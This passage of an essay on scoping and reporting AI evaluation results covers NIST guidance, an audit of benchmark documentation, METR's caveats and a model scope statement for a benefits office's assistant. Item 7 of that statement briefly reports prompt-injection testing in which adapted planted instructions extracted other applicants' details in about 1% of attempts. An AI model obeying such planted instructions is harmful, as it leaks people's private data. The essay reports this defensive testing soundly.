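The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's work and still links to the January draft. The Network asks evaluators to acknowledge any aspects of the ability that they exclude, and to document whether a benchmark measures the ability directly, is only related to it, or predicts some later outcome. An evaluator who does this has much of the material for a scope statement, but the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so the evaluator still has to work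 out which conclusions the material supports.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for tracing a score back to its source. The system records the family of benchmarks, any larger collection the score belongs to, the particular benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. For example, the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is accuracy on the advanced-maths part of the MATH-500 benchmark, in a collection by the company Artificial Analysis. These details show readers how little of mathematics the score covers. The cards are easier to adopt because evaluators don't have to fill in every field, but this also means evaluators can leave out the most important condition.

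These three documents mostly concern tests of a model on set tasks. Two NIST projects come closer to ordinary use. In NIST's ARIA programme, according to GovCIO Media, evaluators combine experts' annotations with feedback from human testers and arrange the results in a tree, so that a reader can move from a summary to specific findings. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The benefits office could use such a method to combine its written test, load test and trial with caseworkers. But two offices with different goals would produce assessments that are hard to compare.

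NIST is also working on guidance about benefits and other changes in what people can do with AI. In November 2026 it asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft called *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SI means super intelligence).

NIST's guidance is not binding, and NIST describes AI 800-2 as a step towards voluntary adoption of better practices. The Network's guidance is advice, and Evaluation Cards are a research project. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a legal requirement. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU AI Act. The Network notes that the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This part of the Code concerns developers of the most advanced models, so it would not apply to a benefits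 office that buys an assistant.

A developer can show that a result holds under particular conditions outside the test, but cannot demonstrate external validity for every possible use. A scope statement is a natural place to name those conditions.

### How far published results comply

Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and exact measure, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the results, such as a generation setting or the instructions given to the model. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

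For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a result, so readers could rarely compare a developer's figure with an independent one. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those differences may come from legitimate changes in configuration, but readers can't check this if the reports omit the settings.

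The audit relies on public databases and automatically generated benchmark summaries. An evaluator may have published a setting in a document that these sources don't include, so the true gaps could be smaller. The audit also measures only how well people document tests, so it would not catch overstated conclusions, such as a misleading headline above a fully documented result.

NIST researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that some evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting". They list among the field's open questions how best to report evaluations and how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards.

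### A specific list of limits and a vague one

METR's study of how maintainers judged AI-written code describes its limits well. METR lists three conclusions that a reader might plausibly draw, about the agents' ability, the comparison with people and the value of benchmarks, and explains why the study doesn't support them. It also puts the point about ability in the opening summary, right after the main result.

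The study also reports one firm finding and one uncertain one. The 24-point gap between the automated scores and maintainers' acceptance rates has a standard error of 2.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 19 to 29 points. Acceptance rates also seemed to improve more slowly than automated scores, by 9.6 points a year, but that figure has a standard error of 5.5, which gives an interval of about −1 to 20. METR calls this finding only suggestive. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

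The Princeton comment to NIST has a much weaker disclaimer, describing its findings on AI agents as "preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks". A reader can't tell from this how many benchmarks were used or which conclusions to avoid. The rest of the sentence weakens the warning by adding that field reports point in the same direction. The comment concludes that the measured differences "ultimately determine whether a system can be safely deployed", although the study didn't follow any deployed systems.

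A better disclaimer would be: "We tested 14 models on two benchmarks. We did not test whether our measures predict failures in deployed systems." It is about as long as the original and much harder to misunderstand. Officials may read only the comment, which is a short letter, and not the far more detailed research paper behind it.

### The press release, rewritten

The benefits office's draft described its assistant as "88.5% accurate, secure and time-saving". After a month of full use and some further tests, it could replace that line with:

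"In the busiest hour of each working day in March, our new assistant correctly answered 76% of caseworkers' questions within 30 seconds. We don't yet know whether it saves them time."

The full scope statement would go on the office's website, with a link from the press release:

1. Claim: In the busiest hour of each working day in March, the assistant correctly answered 76% of caseworkers' requests within 30 seconds.
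2. Configuration and dates: These results are for the version that staff used from 1 to 31 March. It had already taken our written test, and the supplier did not change the model during the month. Staff could not upload documents to it.
3. Strata: We checked a random sample of 500 requests from the busiest hours, so the true rate is probably between 72% and 80%. In the written test, the assistant correctly answered 480 of 500 simple English questions (95% interval 94% to 97%), 255 of 300 complex English questions (81% to 89%), 120 of 150 simple Spanish questions (73% to 86%) and 30 of 50 complex Spanish questions (46% to 72%).
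4. Conditions: Trained caseworkers asked the questions. In the March figure, we counted late and missing answers as failures. The written test had no time limit, and our own staff wrote the questions.
5. Not tested: We have not measured whether the assistant saves time or helps staff make better decisions. We have not tested it on photographed documents or with members of the public.
6. Tested but unresolved: We require 70% accuracy on complex Spanish questions. Our written test was too small to show whether the assistant meets this standard.
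7. Failed: We require that nobody can use a planted instruction to obtain another applicant's details. We tested a separate version that can read uploaded documents. None of 300 published attacks worked, but testers who adapted their attacks succeeded in about 1% of attempts. We therefore do not describe that version as secure.
8. Evidence that would extend the claim: We would need about 200 more complex Spanish questions to get a clearer answer on accuracy. To detect a saving of 0.8 minutes per request, we would need a randomised trial with about 2,450 requests in each group.
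9. Lapse: These figures describe March. We will measure again if the supplier changes the model or servers, if we change the rules it searches or let it read uploads, or if the mix of requests changes noticeably.

The revision leaves out the 88.5% because that figure reflected the test's mix of questions, but it keeps the counts for each question type. It also leaves out "secure" because the evidence counts against it, and "time-saving" because there is no evidence either way.

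### Do caveats work?

Most newspaper readers probably won't read nine numbered points, as the office's press officer might point out, but other people have more reason to. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance, professional credentials and regulatory compliance. An insurer deciding whether to cover the office would want to know about the successful attacks.

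For everyone else, the claim itself has to include its main limits. The best evidence for this comes from health news. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. Each release was assigned to have a headline and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit caveat about cause and effect, both, or neither.

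When the researchers assigned a press release a headline and claim that matched the evidence, 56% of news stories had headlines that matched it, compared with 52% otherwise. When they assigned a release an explicit caveat, 15% of stories included one, compared with 10% otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. These effects look small partly because press officers often wrote cautiously without being asked and didn't always follow the assigned version.

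The researchers therefore also compared press releases by what they contained. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the press release did, compared with 32% when it did not. But when a release contained an explicit caveat, only 20% of stories repeated it. This comparison isn't randomised, so the choice of topic or journalist may explain part of the pattern. Still, journalists seem likely to leave out a caveat that has its own sentence. An office that writes "76% correct within 30 seconds at our busiest time" includes the time limit in the claim, so it doesn't have to rely on a journalist to add it.

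Publishers may also worry that careful wording will get them less attention. In the trial, 55% of press releases got news coverage, whether or not they were assigned to have matching headlines and claims. The confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.7 to 1.3, which is consistent with coverage falling to about 46% or rising to about 61%. So the trial is good evidence against a collapse in coverage but doesn't rule out a modest loss. The trial covered journals, universities and research funders, whereas a company that sells AI products may lose a customer to a competitor with a bolder claim, even if the company gets as much news coverage. But a bold claim can attract a regulator, as Workado's 98% claim did.

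Disclaimers can also turn into boilerplate. Once every report contains "results may vary", readers have no reason to pay attention to it, and the publisher can feel protected without having told them anything. The publisher can check a disclaimer by asking whether it would fit unchanged into a report on a different product. "AI can make mistakes" would fit almost any report, but "the assistant got 20 of 50 complex Spanish questions wrong" would not. Even that sentence would eventually become false if the office kept using it after every update.

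### Safeguards beyond wording

A scope statement has little effect if the office has already decided to launch. As with the score ranges in the STREAM reporting standard, it should write down in advance what it will do with each possible result of its next test, on 200 more complex Spanish questions. With a minimum of 70% and a 95% Wilson interval, the rule would be:

| Correct answers out of 200 | Verdict | What the office does |
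|---|---|---|
| 153 or more | Meets the minimum | Lets the assistant answer these questions |
| 128 to 152 | Inconclusive | Keeps sending them to caseworkers and plans a larger test |
| 127 or fewer | Falls short | Sends them to caseworkers and asks the supplier for a fix |

If the assistant's true accuracy is 60%, it has about an 86% chance of ending up in the bottom row. The middle row matters most because, without it, a manager who wants to launch may treat an unclear result as a pass.

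The office should also give the time limit and the month wherever its headline number appears, including in chart titles, table headings and social media posts, because people copy these separately from the report. Putting the limit in the same sentence as the number probably also makes a language model less likely to omit it from a summary.

A different person or team should approve each of the four claims. A senior caseworker can judge whether the answers are correct, but may know nothing about server capacity. The head of IT could approve the claim about busy mornings, outside security testers could approve the one about attacks, and whoever ran the randomised trial could approve the one about time saved. If nobody will approve a claim, the press officer leaves it out, which would have kept "time-saving" out of the draft.

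Hollek and colleagues divide the work similarly. An evaluation specialist writes the requirements, a subject expert judges whether the tests are relevant, and someone who knows how the organisation uses the system approves the limits. For formal audits, they want the organisation that runs the evaluation to be separate from the one that owns the system. A small office may not have enough staff for all these roles, but it can at least have someone besides the person promoting the assistant also approve the claims about it.

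Someone also has to correct mistakes after publication. If a newspaper reports that the assistant is "76% accurate", the office can reply that this figure counts late answers as failures, and that it expects about 82% of answers to be correct without the time limit. If another newspaper calls the assistant "secure", the office has less incentive to correct it, so it should assign that job in advance to the person responsible for the security claim. It should keep a dated list of corrections, including changes to its own figures, on the same page as the scope statement. Readers of OpenAI's Astra announcement had no such list, and Forlini had to compare archived copies to find which scores had changed.
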